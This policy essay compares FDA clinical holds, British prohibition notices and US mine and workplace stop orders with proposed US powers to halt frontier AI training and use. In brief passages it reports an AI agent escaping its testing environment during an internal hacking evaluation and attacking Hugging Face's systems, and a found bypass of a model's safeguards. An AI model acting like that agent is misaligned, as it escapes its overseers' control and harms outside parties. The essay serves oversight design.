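# What stop orders in drug trials and workplaces teach about halting AI training

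## What a stop order is, and what it could stop in AI

A stop order is an official command to halt an activity, and it is binding before any court has decided whether the activity is unlawful. Governments use stop orders where harm could occur before a court rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, can suspend a trial of an experimental drug with a clinical hold. British safety inspectors can halt dangerous work with a prohibition notice, and US mine inspectors can clear people from a dangerous part of a mine with a withdrawal order.

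Some members of the US Congress want a similar power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several bills would create one, but none is law as of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from July. The White House's June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

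### Three features

Most orders this serious come from a judge, but an official issues a stop order. It normally takes effect immediately, so the firm has to stop first and argue afterwards. Because the order is meant to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, the official doesn't have to show that the firm broke any rule.

A stop order doesn't require guilt, which is probably the hardest part to accept for anyone who thinks of state coercion in terms of crime and punishment. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a clinical hold, and one is that the sponsor, the company or institution behind the trial, has supplied too little information for anyone to assess the risk to the people taking the drug. The sponsor may have done nothing wrong, and the drug may turn out to be harmless. Fault can still matter, since a misleading brochure for the doctors running the trial is also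 a ground for a hold.

AI has had one episode that came close to a stop order. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the AI developer Anthropic. According to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), in the congressional newspaper Roll Call, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month. Like a stop order, the restriction took effect quickly, without a court's finding of fault, and out of worry about what people might do with the models next. But its legal form was an export control, a rule about who may receive a technology, and it applied only to foreign nationals.

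### What a stop order is not

Several other measures can also keep a firm from doing something, and people often run them together with stop orders.

A refused licence is the easiest thing to confuse with a stop order. A licensing system prohibits an activity until an official approves it, as the MONITOR Act would do for the release of advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current practice as already a de facto licensing system, run under a framework the administration has not published. The two designs differ in what happens when officials don't act. If the regulator is slow, short of staff or undecided, a licence applicant has to wait, whereas a firm that faces only the possibility of a stop order can carry on. The distinction is less clear when the FDA places a hold on a trial that has not yet begun, which probably feels much like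 a refusal to the sponsor.

Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer that broke the bill's transparency rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to compel compliance. A fine punishes a firm for something it has already done, and a rich enough firm can pay it and continue. An injunction can make a firm stop, but the government has to persuade a judge first. Under a stop order, the activity stops first, and the firm has to persuade someone to let it resume.

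A product recall applies to goods that have already left the factory, as when a car maker calls in vehicles with faulty airbags. An AI developer can recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

A stop order applies to a particular activity at a particular firm, while competitors keep working. A general moratorium covers a whole field, regardless of any one firm's conduct. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 leaned toward a moratorium without calling for one. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

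Finally, a firm can voluntarily pause or restrict its own work. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, before the June controls. A firm can act sooner than any regulator because it has the evidence first, but it can also end the pause whenever it wants.

### What there is to stop

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is a computation, often using many thousands of chips, that adjusts the weights step by step until the model performs well on its training data.

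US bills often use computing power to decide which models count as frontier models. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would need a little under four months to reach it. An official who knows about a run of this size would therefore have time to step in before it finishes.

During a training run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint after a crash or a stop order, so the developer loses only the work done since the last save and the use of the chips during the halt. But a checkpoint is also a model that somebody can run, and an order that ends the computation leaves the latest one in storage.

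Training continues after the first run. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it on a narrower set of examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power for all of this towards its threshold. Anyone drafting a stop order would need to be just as careful, because an order against "the training run" that covered only the original run would leave the developer free to add new abilities to the finished model.

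Then people start to use it. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model it has not released, for instance to write code or help with research. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service on the developer's servers or as weights to download. The FRONTIER Act uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to third parties, except those whose main job is to help develop or evaluate it, such as outside testers. The bill would separately require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months.

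An incident in July 2026 is the best reason so far for a stop order to cover internal use of a model, even if the public can't access it. Hugging Face, an AI company, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The agent was running on models from OpenAI, one of them unreleased. Roll Call reported that it had broken out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation, in which OpenAI was prompting models to attempt advanced attacks in order to measure their hacking ability. A power to block releases would not have applied to this internal test. A power over internal use would have allowed an official to order a stop, but it might not have helped, since the official would have needed some reason to intervene before the test went wrong.

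A stop order can be partial. The FDA can impose a partial hold, which stops some of a trial, such as a high dose, and lets the rest continue. Similarly, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a firm either to slow a model down or to shut it off, as Politico reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### Four questions for any stop power

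A law that creates a stop power has to settle at least these four things, and much of the disagreement over the AI bills is about how to settle them.

1. What evidence is enough? Lawyers speak of the evidentiary threshold: how strong the evidence of danger must be before an official may act. The FDA can stop a trial because it knows too little. A British inspector needs a "risk of serious personal injury", in the statutory phrase that the law firm Gateley quotes in its guide to prohibition notices. The trigger in the FRONTIER Act is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That is a far larger harm than the older regimes ask for, and the definition has no counterpart to the FDA's ground of missing information.

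2. Who decides? For a clinical hold it is usually the director of the FDA division that reviews the drug, and for a prohibition notice it is the inspector who visited the site. Both are specialists fairly close to the facts. Under the SAFE AI Act the decision would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the Cabinet, as Hashim and colleagues describe it. A Cabinet member has more standing in a fight with a powerful company, and is presumably also easier for that company to lobby.

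3. How can the firm object? British firms have 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and the notice stays in force meanwhile unless the tribunal grants a stay, a decision that suspends the order during the challenge. A drug sponsor mostly objects by fixing the problem: it answers the FDA's concerns in writing, and the agency then has 30 days to decide whether the answer is good enough. A sponsor that thinks the agency is simply wrong can ask for reconsideration.

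4. What makes the firm obey? Ignoring a prohibition notice is a crime. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on money, with penalties of up to $20 million for each day that a firm defies a shutdown order. For scale, the July FRONTIER Act reserves its top tier for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $9 million a day. The penalty would roughly triple the daily bill of a firm at the bottom of that tier, and would matter much less to one that spends ten times as much. Willingness isn't the whole problem, either. The Kill Switch Act would also require firms to build the technical means to shut their models down, on the theory that a firm can't obey an order it has no way to carry out.

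The answers depend on each other. It is easier to tolerate an inspector who acts alone and on the spot if a tribunal can cancel the notice soon afterwards. A demanding threshold prevents some of the unjustified orders that an appeal would otherwise have to correct, but it also leaves more dangers unstopped. This is a reason to be wary of copying a single feature of drug or workplace law, such as the speed of the prohibition notice, into an AI bill on its own.

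### Why drug trials and workplaces

Drug trials and workplaces are useful comparisons because in both cases officials have to act before they know whether they are right. A drug trial tests whether a drug is safe and whether it works, so the regulator has to decide whether the trial is too dangerous to run before the result is in. Frontier AI development is similar, since developers learn much of what a model can do by training it and then testing it. On a building site the danger may be plainer, but an accident is still only a possibility, and if the inspector's notice prevents it, there will never be an accident to prove that the notice was needed. Anyone who halts a training run will have the same difficulty proving that the halt was needed.

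Both powers have also been used for decades. The British one dates from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The safety regulator lists its notices on a public register, and Gateley warns clients that this can damage a firm's reputation. The record is long enough to study how often officials use the power, how firms fare on appeal and whether they comply, while the record for AI covers only a few weeks in June 2026.

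Drug trials and workplaces resemble different parts of AI development. A drug trial is a planned experiment, much like a training run, but its sponsor has to submit the plan and AI developers don't. Internal use of a model is more like a factory or building site, where work is already under way and inspectors assess whatever they find when they visit. The law in both settings also recognizes that stopping can be dangerous. The FDA can let patients who are already taking a drug stay on it during a hold if that is safer for them, and a British inspector can defer a notice when halting a process partway through would create a new risk.

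## How the FDA stops a drug trial

US law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so a company that wants to test one on people has to ask the FDA for an exemption. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), the procedure for the agency's biologics centre, describes the investigational new drug application (IND) as a request for that exemption. A clinical hold therefore delays or suspends something the company already needed the FDA's permission to do. Nobody needs an exemption to train an AI model, which probably makes an order to stop training harder to justify.

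The application contains the plan for the trial, the results of animal tests and details of how the sponsor makes the drug. It also includes the investigator brochure, in which the sponsor tells the doctors running the trial what it knows about the drug.

### Thirty days to object

Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an application takes effect and the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold. The FDA can give the go-ahead sooner, but the sponsor doesn't need it once the 30 days have passed. So the sponsor has to file and wait, as a licence applicant would, but the FDA can't block a trial by doing nothing.

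The FDA's drugs centre handles holds on trials of most medicines, and its biologics centre handles those for vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. In the drugs centre, specialist reviewers check the application against the criteria for a hold and note what information would fix any problem. A team leader who disagrees with a reviewer files a separate review. The division director then makes the decision and can't delegate it further down, according to FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drugs centre's manual.

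Some holds arrive at the last moment. The biotech company PharmaCyte submitted an application for a pancreatic cancer trial on 2 September 2020, and *Study in a box* (Landenberger, 2020) reported that the company announced a hold 30 days later, on 2 October. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that the agency may begin asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold after several rounds of questions. Pink Sheet also reported a suspicion that the agency asks the questions to give itself more time.

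Peter Marks, then head of the biologics centre, gave other reasons for the number of holds on cell and gene therapies, including inexperienced sponsors, applications missing key pieces and his centre's workload. Both accounts could be right. A director who is still unsure on day 30 can either order a hold or let the trial start, and a hold feels safer. Since December 2023 the biologics centre has aimed to send its questions by day 21, as resources allow. An AI law that let training go ahead unless officials objected within a short notice period would put them in the same position as that director.

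### Stopping a trial that has begun

The FDA can also order a hold at any time after a trial starts. It relies heavily on sponsors to tell it about problems. Sponsors have to report serious and unexpected adverse experiences promptly. Once a year, they also send the agency a list of participants who died, with the cause of each death, and a list of those who dropped out in association with an adverse experience.

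If the trial hasn't started, a hold means nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, the sponsor can't put anyone new on the drug, and patients already taking it should stop. If the sponsor thinks those patients would be safer staying on the drug, it needs the FDA's specific permission to keep treating them.

The agency can give the order by telephone. It must identify the trials that have to stop and briefly explain why, then send a written explanation within 30 days. The FDA originally proposed a 15-day limit but decided that might not be enough time for a complete explanation. A sponsor can therefore spend a month under a hold before it has the full reasons in writing.

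### What the FDA has to find

The grounds for a hold are in section 312.42 of the FDA's regulations. For a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, any one of these is enough:

1. People in the trial face, or would face, "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
2. The investigators, the doctors running the trial, don't have the training and experience for it.
3. The investigator brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
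4. The application doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks to participants.
5. The trial is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but it excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. (There are exceptions, for instance if another trial is open to them.)

The fifth ground is about access to trials, and the FDA can use it to stop a trial that excludes people out of too much caution.

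In Phases 2 and 3, when sponsors test whether the drug works and usually enrol more people, the FDA can also stop a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". When the agency wrote the rules in 1987, some commenters objected that it should not stop a trial merely because it disliked the science. The agency answered in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that a trial that can't produce useful results exposes people to risk for nothing. But it accepted that the word "clearly" placed a substantial burden on the agency. It also chose not to make poor design a ground for stopping Phase 1 trials, to avoid impeding early innovation, and conceded that some poorly designed studies would go ahead as a result.

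The agency has wider powers over trials whose design isn't "adequate and well-controlled", which roughly means they can't give reliable evidence about whether the drug works. It can halt such a trial if it is drawing patients away from a better one. The Commissioner, who heads the FDA, can also halt one if continuing it would not be in the public interest.

### "Unreasonable and significant risk"

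The regulation sets no numerical threshold for this phrase. "Significant" presumably refers to how likely and how serious the harm is, and "unreasonable" to whether anything justifies the risk. Severe side effects might be a reasonable risk for a cancer patient with no other treatment left but not for a healthy volunteer.

The FDA can object to a trial's plan before anyone has been harmed, even if harm isn't imminent. One of its own examples is a trial that would give every participant a dose at the same time, when the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction. Staggering the doses would let the doctors see how the first person reacts before they dose the others.

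The agency also interprets this ground for a hold broadly. For example, the regulations list poor manufacturing controls only as a reason to terminate an application, but the FDA explained in 1987 that they could also justify a hold if they exposed participants to an unreasonable and significant risk.

### Stopping a trial because information is missing

Under the risk ground, the FDA needs some reason to think that the trial is dangerous. Under the missing-information ground, it only has to find that the application lacks required information that reviewers need to assess the risks. The trial can't start until the sponsor supplies that information, so in effect the burden of proof is on the sponsor.

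The missing information can be very basic. In fiscal year 2013 the drugs centre put 125 new applications on hold within their first 30 days, and 60 of those had problems with product quality. In 22 of the 60, the sponsor did not provide a proper certificate of analysis, the laboratory record of what a batch contains. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the section on chemistry and manufacturing, and two didn't describe what was in the placebo.

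Clinical problems contributed to 67 of the 125 holds, and in 62 of those the FDA wasn't reacting to a sign that the drug had harmed people. It mostly objected to missing safeguards, such as criteria for when to stop dosing a patient. The FDA may have based some of these holds on the risk ground, since a trial without safeguards can itself be dangerous. Still, most of the clinical objections concerned the plan and the paperwork, as one would expect for trials that hadn't started.

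The FDA can use the same ground against a running trial. Astellas, a Japanese drug company, was testing a gene therapy called AT845 for late-onset Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder, when one participant developed nerve damage. The agency said it had too little information to assess the risk to participants and asked for more about the case, according to the consultancy Health Advances (2023). That lack of information was enough to justify a hold, so the FDA didn't have to show that the therapy had caused the damage. The hold lasted from June 2022 to January 2023, according to Pink Sheet.

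The FDA can use this ground only when the regulations already require the missing information, and it must specify what is missing and what the sponsor should do about it. An AI law that copied this ground would need a similar list, written in advance, of what a developer must know and submit about a model. Without one, an official could demand almost anything, and a developer could argue that nothing was missing.

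### Partial holds

The drugs centre ordered 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, including 121 partial ones, according to Pink Sheet. Some apply to a single trial or to one group of patients. The centre can also let current trials continue but forbid new ones until the sponsor fixes a problem.

The FDA stopped enrolment in a trial of emavusertib, a drug for blood cancers, but let patients who were benefiting continue at doses of up to 300 mg twice a day, according to OncLive's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Study Evaluating Emavusertib*. The agency wanted more data on a toxic effect and on how the company would choose the dose for the next phase.

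MacroGenics, a US biotech company, paused enrolment in a trial of its cancer drug lorigerlimab. Four patients had suffered serious safety events, and one death was related to the treatment. The company told the FDA about the pause, and the agency then imposed a partial hold that barred new patients but let current ones stay on the drug, as CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reported.

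When the company sponsoring a trial has already paused it, an FDA hold still matters because the company can no longer end the pause on its own. If a sponsor tells the biologics centre that it has stopped a trial for safety reasons and is investigating, staff can impose a hold without first trying to resolve the problem. Something similar could be useful in AI, where developers have sometimes held back their own models.

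### Holds after misconduct

The FDA can halt a trial when the danger comes from the person running it. Under *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004), it may order a hold if there is "credible evidence" that an investigator has seriously violated the rules for trials or submitted false information in a required report. It can extend the hold to other trials involving the same investigator.

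This is still a safety measure, and the agency uses it where the misconduct puts participants at unreasonable and significant risk. The FDA has separate enforcement actions for punishing investigators, but it says these may take too long to protect people in ongoing trials. A hold lets it act on credible evidence before it pursues punishment. If only one of several investigators is unqualified, the hold would ordinarily cover only the part of the study that person conducts.

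### The duty to talk first

Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk". In the drugs centre, a manager at team-leader level or above must join the discussion, and staff must keep a record of it.

Companies wanted more than this in 1987. One commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, longer notice of other holds, and a right to speak to the responsible official before any hold took effect. Another wanted holds unrelated to participants' safety or rights to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused, pointing out that its reviewers had only 30 days to judge a new trial and that sponsors could significantly change a running trial without telling the agency in advance. Because a trial can start without the FDA's approval, the agency wanted to be able to stop one without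 much procedure.

This protects the sponsor fairly weakly, since the FDA only has to attempt a discussion. In March 2023 Brett Guthrie, chair of the House health subcommittee, and Anna Eshoo, its senior Democrat, wrote to Marks, concerned that his centre was ordering holds over issues it might have settled by talking to sponsors.

### Getting a hold lifted

The FDA has 30 days to answer a sponsor, but the count starts only when it receives a "complete response", one that addresses every problem in the hold letter. The agency can then lift the hold, reduce it to a partial one or keep it in place, and it has to give reasons. It can keep the hold even after a complete response if the sponsor's answers don't solve the problems. If a response is incomplete, the drugs centre tells the sponsor within 14 days and the biologics centre within 30.

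A hold also reverses the effect of the FDA's silence. A trial can start if the agency says nothing for 30 days, but once on hold, it stays stopped until the agency allows it to proceed, even if the agency misses its own deadline to respond. The FDA misses that deadline for a minority of sponsors. According to its performance report for fiscal year 2025, it received 288 complete responses to holds from sponsors in fiscal 2024 and answered 263 of them on time, or 91%. Of the 239 it received in fiscal 2025, it had answered 197 on time by the end of September 2025, 25 were late and 17 were not yet due. It therefore met the deadline for 89% of those due, just short of the 90% target.

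### How termination differs from a hold

Unlike a hold, termination under section 312.44 ends the application. The sponsor must end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. The FDA generally tries informal talks or a hold first. The grounds for termination overlap with those for a hold, but many involve fault, such as false statements to the agency or a failure to report injuries. eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* sets out an ordinary procedure and an emergency one.

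| | Clinical hold | Ordinary termination | Immediate termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Unreasonable risk, missing information or, in later phases, clearly deficient design | Similar grounds, plus several kinds of fault | "Immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals" |
| Who acts | Division director | The FDA, after a written proposal | Director of the drugs or biologics centre |
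| Sponsor's chance to respond | Discussion beforehand, unless the risk is immediate | 30 days to explain or correct, then a possible hearing | Possible hearing afterwards |
| What stops | Some or all trials | All trials | All trials |
| Way back | Fix the problem | File a new application | Show that the danger is gone |

The FDA *may* order a hold when it finds one of the grounds, but it *must* terminate the trial once it concludes that there is an immediate and substantial danger. The FRONTIER Act's trigger for an emergency order against an AI developer is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is much closer to the standard for termination than to the standard for a hold. The FDA can step in well before a danger is imminent, and it usually does so with a hold, the milder measure.

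If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. If the application stays inactive for five years, the FDA may terminate it.

### How often holds happen, and why

Confidentiality rules prevent the FDA from discussing problems with individual applications, so the public usually learns of a hold only if the sponsor announces it. The holds that become public are therefore not a representative sample. They probably include a disproportionate number from companies with shareholders to inform and from trials in which something alarming happened.

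The best figures for ordinary applications are from fiscal year 2013, when the drugs centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold in the first 30 days. The rate for cancer drugs was similar. Among applications from 2014 to 2017, the FDA put 75 of 956 products on hold, and two thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun, according to an article on the blog Awesome Capital (2024). The drugs centre received 1,960 new applications in 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. At the 2013 rate, that would mean about 175 early holds, though the rate may well have changed.

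Total holds in the FDA's drugs centre, which include those on running trials, rose from 198 in 2012 to 234 in 2018 and 380 in 2022, according to Pink Sheet. Holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. But CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reported that an analysis of four years of holds found a disproportionate share were on these therapies.

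The Wall Street Journal counted many more holds across the whole agency, an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021 and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). Pink Sheet's figures for the two centres in 2022 add up to 495. The counts cover slightly different periods, but that can't explain such a large gap, so the two publications probably define a hold differently. By either count, holds are routine, and the FDA orders hundreds of them a year.

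In the 2013 figures, product quality and clinical issues were about equally common reasons for a hold, although guides for sponsors, such as NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, often name quality as the most common. Quality was the only problem in 35 of the 125 holds, and clinical issues were the only problem in 34. If holds with several reasons are included, clinical issues come first with 67, followed by quality with 60 and animal toxicology with 39.

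Holds that companies announce follow an actual injury more often than holds on new applications, which tend to happen because the sponsor hasn't provided enough evidence. Among 33 announced holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, the most common trigger was a patient's injury or death. In another set of 65 holds, Health Advances attributed 49 to clinical safety issues and 14 to manufacturing.

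### How long they last

Of the 125 applications on hold in 2013, 64 came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days. The quickest took 32 days and the slowest 341. The median leaves out the 61 applications that didn't come off hold in that year, and including them would probably raise it to a little under a year. More than 95% of all the new applications were active within a year, because most of them had never been on hold.

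The FDA had lifted about 80% of the 33 cell and gene therapy holds by the time the researchers finished counting. The lifted holds lasted an average of 6.2 months, a figure that excludes holds that had not ended. The agency most often asked for changes to the trial plan.

### One hold from start to finish

The FDA twice placed holds on trials of lovo-cel, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease from the US company bluebird bio. The first hold, in 2021, came after a participant was diagnosed with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can develop into leukaemia.

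The second began with a patient under 18 who had persistent anaemia, though not severe enough to need regular transfusions. In December 2021, before anyone knew whether the therapy had caused the anaemia, the FDA imposed a partial hold that applied only to patients under 18. The cause was an underlying genetic condition, according to Clinical Leader (2024). The FDA lifted the hold in December 2022, with procedures in place to screen future participants for the condition, and later approved the therapy as Lyfgenia.

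The agency imposed the hold because of one unexplained case. The hold lasted a year, about twice the average for announced cell and gene therapy holds, and during that time young people with sickle cell disease couldn't start the treatment in the trial. But the hold didn't apply to adults, and by the end the sponsor knew which patients to screen out.

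## How inspectors stop dangerous work

Most employers, unlike drug companies, can start work without a regulator's approval, so the first official to object is often an inspector who finds the work already under way. If the manager won't stop, a British inspector can order the work to stop, but in most American workplaces only a court can. American mine inspectors, however, can order people out of part of a mine themselves, and the law often requires them to do so.

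### The British inspector's opinion

Section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity if the inspector "is of the opinion" that the activity involves "a risk of serious personal injury". Because an opinion is enough, the inspector can serve the notice during a visit, without laboratory results or a colleague's approval.

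The threshold is fairly low. The injury doesn't have to be imminent, and the section sets no minimum probability. It also contains nothing about whether the work is worth the risk, whereas the FDA has to find that a risk is "unreasonable" as well as significant. The inspector can act before the work begins if it is "likely" to go ahead. An inspector who sees a badly built scaffold can therefore forbid its use before anybody climbs it.

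The Rotary Yorkshire and Chevron cases were about what a tribunal should do when later evidence suggests that the inspector's opinion was wrong.

In the notice, the inspector must:

1. state the opinion that there is, or will be, a risk of serious personal injury;
2. specify what creates the risk;
3. name any safety law that the inspector thinks the firm is breaking, and give reasons; and
4. direct that the activity must not go on unless the firm puts these matters right.

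The inspector has to name a law only if he or she thinks there is a breach, so a notice that names no law can still be valid. This is useful when a new machine, or an unusual arrangement of old ones, is dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. AI regulators would often face such unforeseen dangers.

The wording of the direction also affects who decides when work can resume. The ban applies "unless" the firm has fixed the problem, so a firm that has fixed it can apparently restart without waiting for the inspector to come back. If the firm restarts and the repair turns out to be inadequate, it has breached the notice, which is a crime. A drug sponsor, by contrast, has to wait until the FDA agrees that the problem is solved. An AI regulator would probably want the FDA's rule, because it is much harder to tell whether a developer has fixed a model's tendency to break out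 of its testing environment than to see whether a scaffold now has a guard rail.

A prohibition notice takes effect immediately if the inspector states this in the notice, and otherwise at the end of a period the inspector sets. Gateley describes immediate notices as the usual kind.

Inspectors can also stop work that risks injuries that develop slowly. In July 2026 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, as the law firm Gordons reported in *The HSE issues first ever Prohibition Notice* (2026). The provider carried out health surveillance, checking workers for early signs of diseases caused by their jobs. Its staff were unqualified and unsupervised, so they might have missed those signs. The lawyer Kevin Bridges, in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, quotes the regulator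 calling the possible harm "serious and irreversible".

In that case, HSE stopped the firm whose bad checks created the danger. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an order against an outside tester whose poor evaluations could let a dangerous model pass.

Other bodies besides HSE have inspectors. Section 18 of the Act makes the Office for Nuclear Regulation responsible for nuclear sites, and ministers can make local authorities responsible for other workplaces. HSE and the local authorities must by law work together to keep enforcement consistent, presumably because inspectors use the power based on their own opinions, and its use could otherwise vary a good deal from one town to the next.

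### Improvement notices leave work running

An inspector who finds a breach of the law but no serious danger can serve an improvement notice. The notice sets a deadline for the employer to comply with the Act, according to *Health and Safety at Work Act*, a guide on Politics.co.uk. Work continues in the meantime.

An inspector can issue an improvement notice only if the employer is breaking a rule, because the notice is meant to enforce that rule. A prohibition notice is more severe but doesn't require a breach, because it is meant to prevent injury, and people can be hurt by work that is perfectly legal.

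One site can receive both prohibition and improvement notices. According to an HSE press release, HSE served nine notices on Nofax Enterprises over a site on Dalston Lane, five of them prohibition notices. The other four were presumably improvement notices. The company's failings included exposing workers to wood dust and taking too few precautions against covid.

Nofax later pleaded guilty to breaking the 1974 Act, and in March 2025 the court ordered it to pay a total of £88,812.68. The inspection probably took place years before that hearing, given the mention of covid. If the inspector had needed a conviction to stop the dangerous work, it could have continued until then.

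### American workplaces: the inspector warns and a court decides

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects most kinds of American workplace apart from mines. Its inspectors can't order dangerous work to stop. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives that power to the federal district courts (the section is reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*).

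The section covers a danger if it is reasonable to expect that it could kill or seriously injure someone right away, or sooner than OSHA's ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. An inspector who finds one must tell the employer and the affected workers about it, and that he or she is recommending that the Secretary of Labor take the matter to court. If the Secretary agrees, the government petitions a judge.

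In practice, OSHA tries persuasion first. When someone complains of an imminent danger, the agency sends an inspector immediately, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. If the employer doesn't correct the hazard, OSHA may issue a citation, a formal accusation that the employer broke the law. It may also post a Notice of Imminent Danger at the site and ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order.

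The warning probably stops a lot of work without a court order. Once the notice is posted, workers know about the danger, and employers who carry on will find it hard to claim they didn't know about it if somebody gets hurt. But an employer willing to take that risk can keep going until the court acts.

The judge can act quickly, and can even issue a restraining order for up to five days without notifying the employer. The delay comes mainly from the inspector having to persuade the Secretary, who then has to persuade the judge.

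If the Secretary's failure to act is arbitrary or capricious, Congress lets a worker who may be injured as a result sue to make the Secretary go to court. This kind of remedy for inaction is rare, and most arguments about stop powers concern officials who stop too much.

A court order can also let some people stay in the dangerous area, including those removing the danger and those shutting the work down safely. In a plant with a continuous process, which can be hard to restart from cold, the judge can let enough staff stay to keep it ready to resume.

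### American mines: the inspector clears the area

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) belongs to the same department as OSHA, but its inspectors have much stronger powers. The official text of the Mine Act in govinfo's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* includes several grounds on which an inspector can order people out. These are the main ones:

| Section | What the inspector has to find | Does it require a breach of the law? | Who has to leave |
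|---|---|---|---|
| 103(k) | An accident has happened | No | Whoever the inspector thinks should, for safety |
| 104(b) | The operator missed the deadline for fixing a violation and shouldn't get more time | Yes | Everyone in the affected area |
| 104(d) | The operator committed a second violation through "unwarrantable failure" within 90 days | Yes | Everyone in the affected area |
| 104(e) | There is a serious violation within 90 days of a warning about a pattern of them | Yes | Everyone in the affected area |
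| 104(g) | A miner hasn't had the required safety training | Yes | That miner, without loss of pay |
| 107(a) | There is an imminent danger | No | Everyone in the dangerous area |

An American mine inspector *may* give orders after an accident but *must* give them on all the other grounds. A British inspector always has a choice. The American rule gives a mine manager less to argue about, since the inspector can't let the mine off as a favour. The inspector still has some discretion, though, in deciding whether a danger is imminent.

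The 1969 Coal Act defines an **imminent danger** as a hazard in a mine that is reasonably likely to kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed. OSHA's statute has a very similar definition. Both measure imminence partly by how long the danger would take to remove. Under this wording, a hazard that takes a week to fix could be imminent even if nobody expects an injury today.

So the two American agencies look for nearly the same kind of danger, and they differ mainly in who can order the stop.

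An inspector can issue a 107(a) order even when a mine hasn't violated a safety standard. At the Cottonwood Mine, an inspector issued one to Utah Power & Light because the drivers of some diesel scoops, a type of mine vehicle, had limited visibility. The order didn't accuse the company of violating any safety standard, according to a 1991 decision by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), an independent body that reviews MSHA's orders. The company contested the order and apparently won.

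**Accidents.** Mine operators must report a death within 15 minutes, as well as any injury or entrapment that could well cause one. Section 103(k) then lets an inspector at the mine give any order the inspector considers appropriate for people's safety. The operator also needs the inspector's approval for its plan to return the affected area to normal.

This power is very broad because the inspector doesn't have to predict another accident, and some in the industry think MSHA has applied it too widely. The trade magazine Equipment World complained in *Section 103(k) Shutdowns* that a judge had counted an unplanned roof fall as an accident, and that MSHA had issued at least two of these orders when nothing discernible had happened.

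After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an official with a similar power over AI could have controlled what OpenAI did next with the models involved, without first having to show that another attack was likely.

Section 104(d) covers repeated careless violations that don't cause an imminent danger. An inspector first issues a citation for a violation that could significantly contribute to a hazard and that resulted from an "unwarrantable failure", which roughly means a failure the operator had no excuse for. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable violation within 90 days, everyone has to leave the area it affects.

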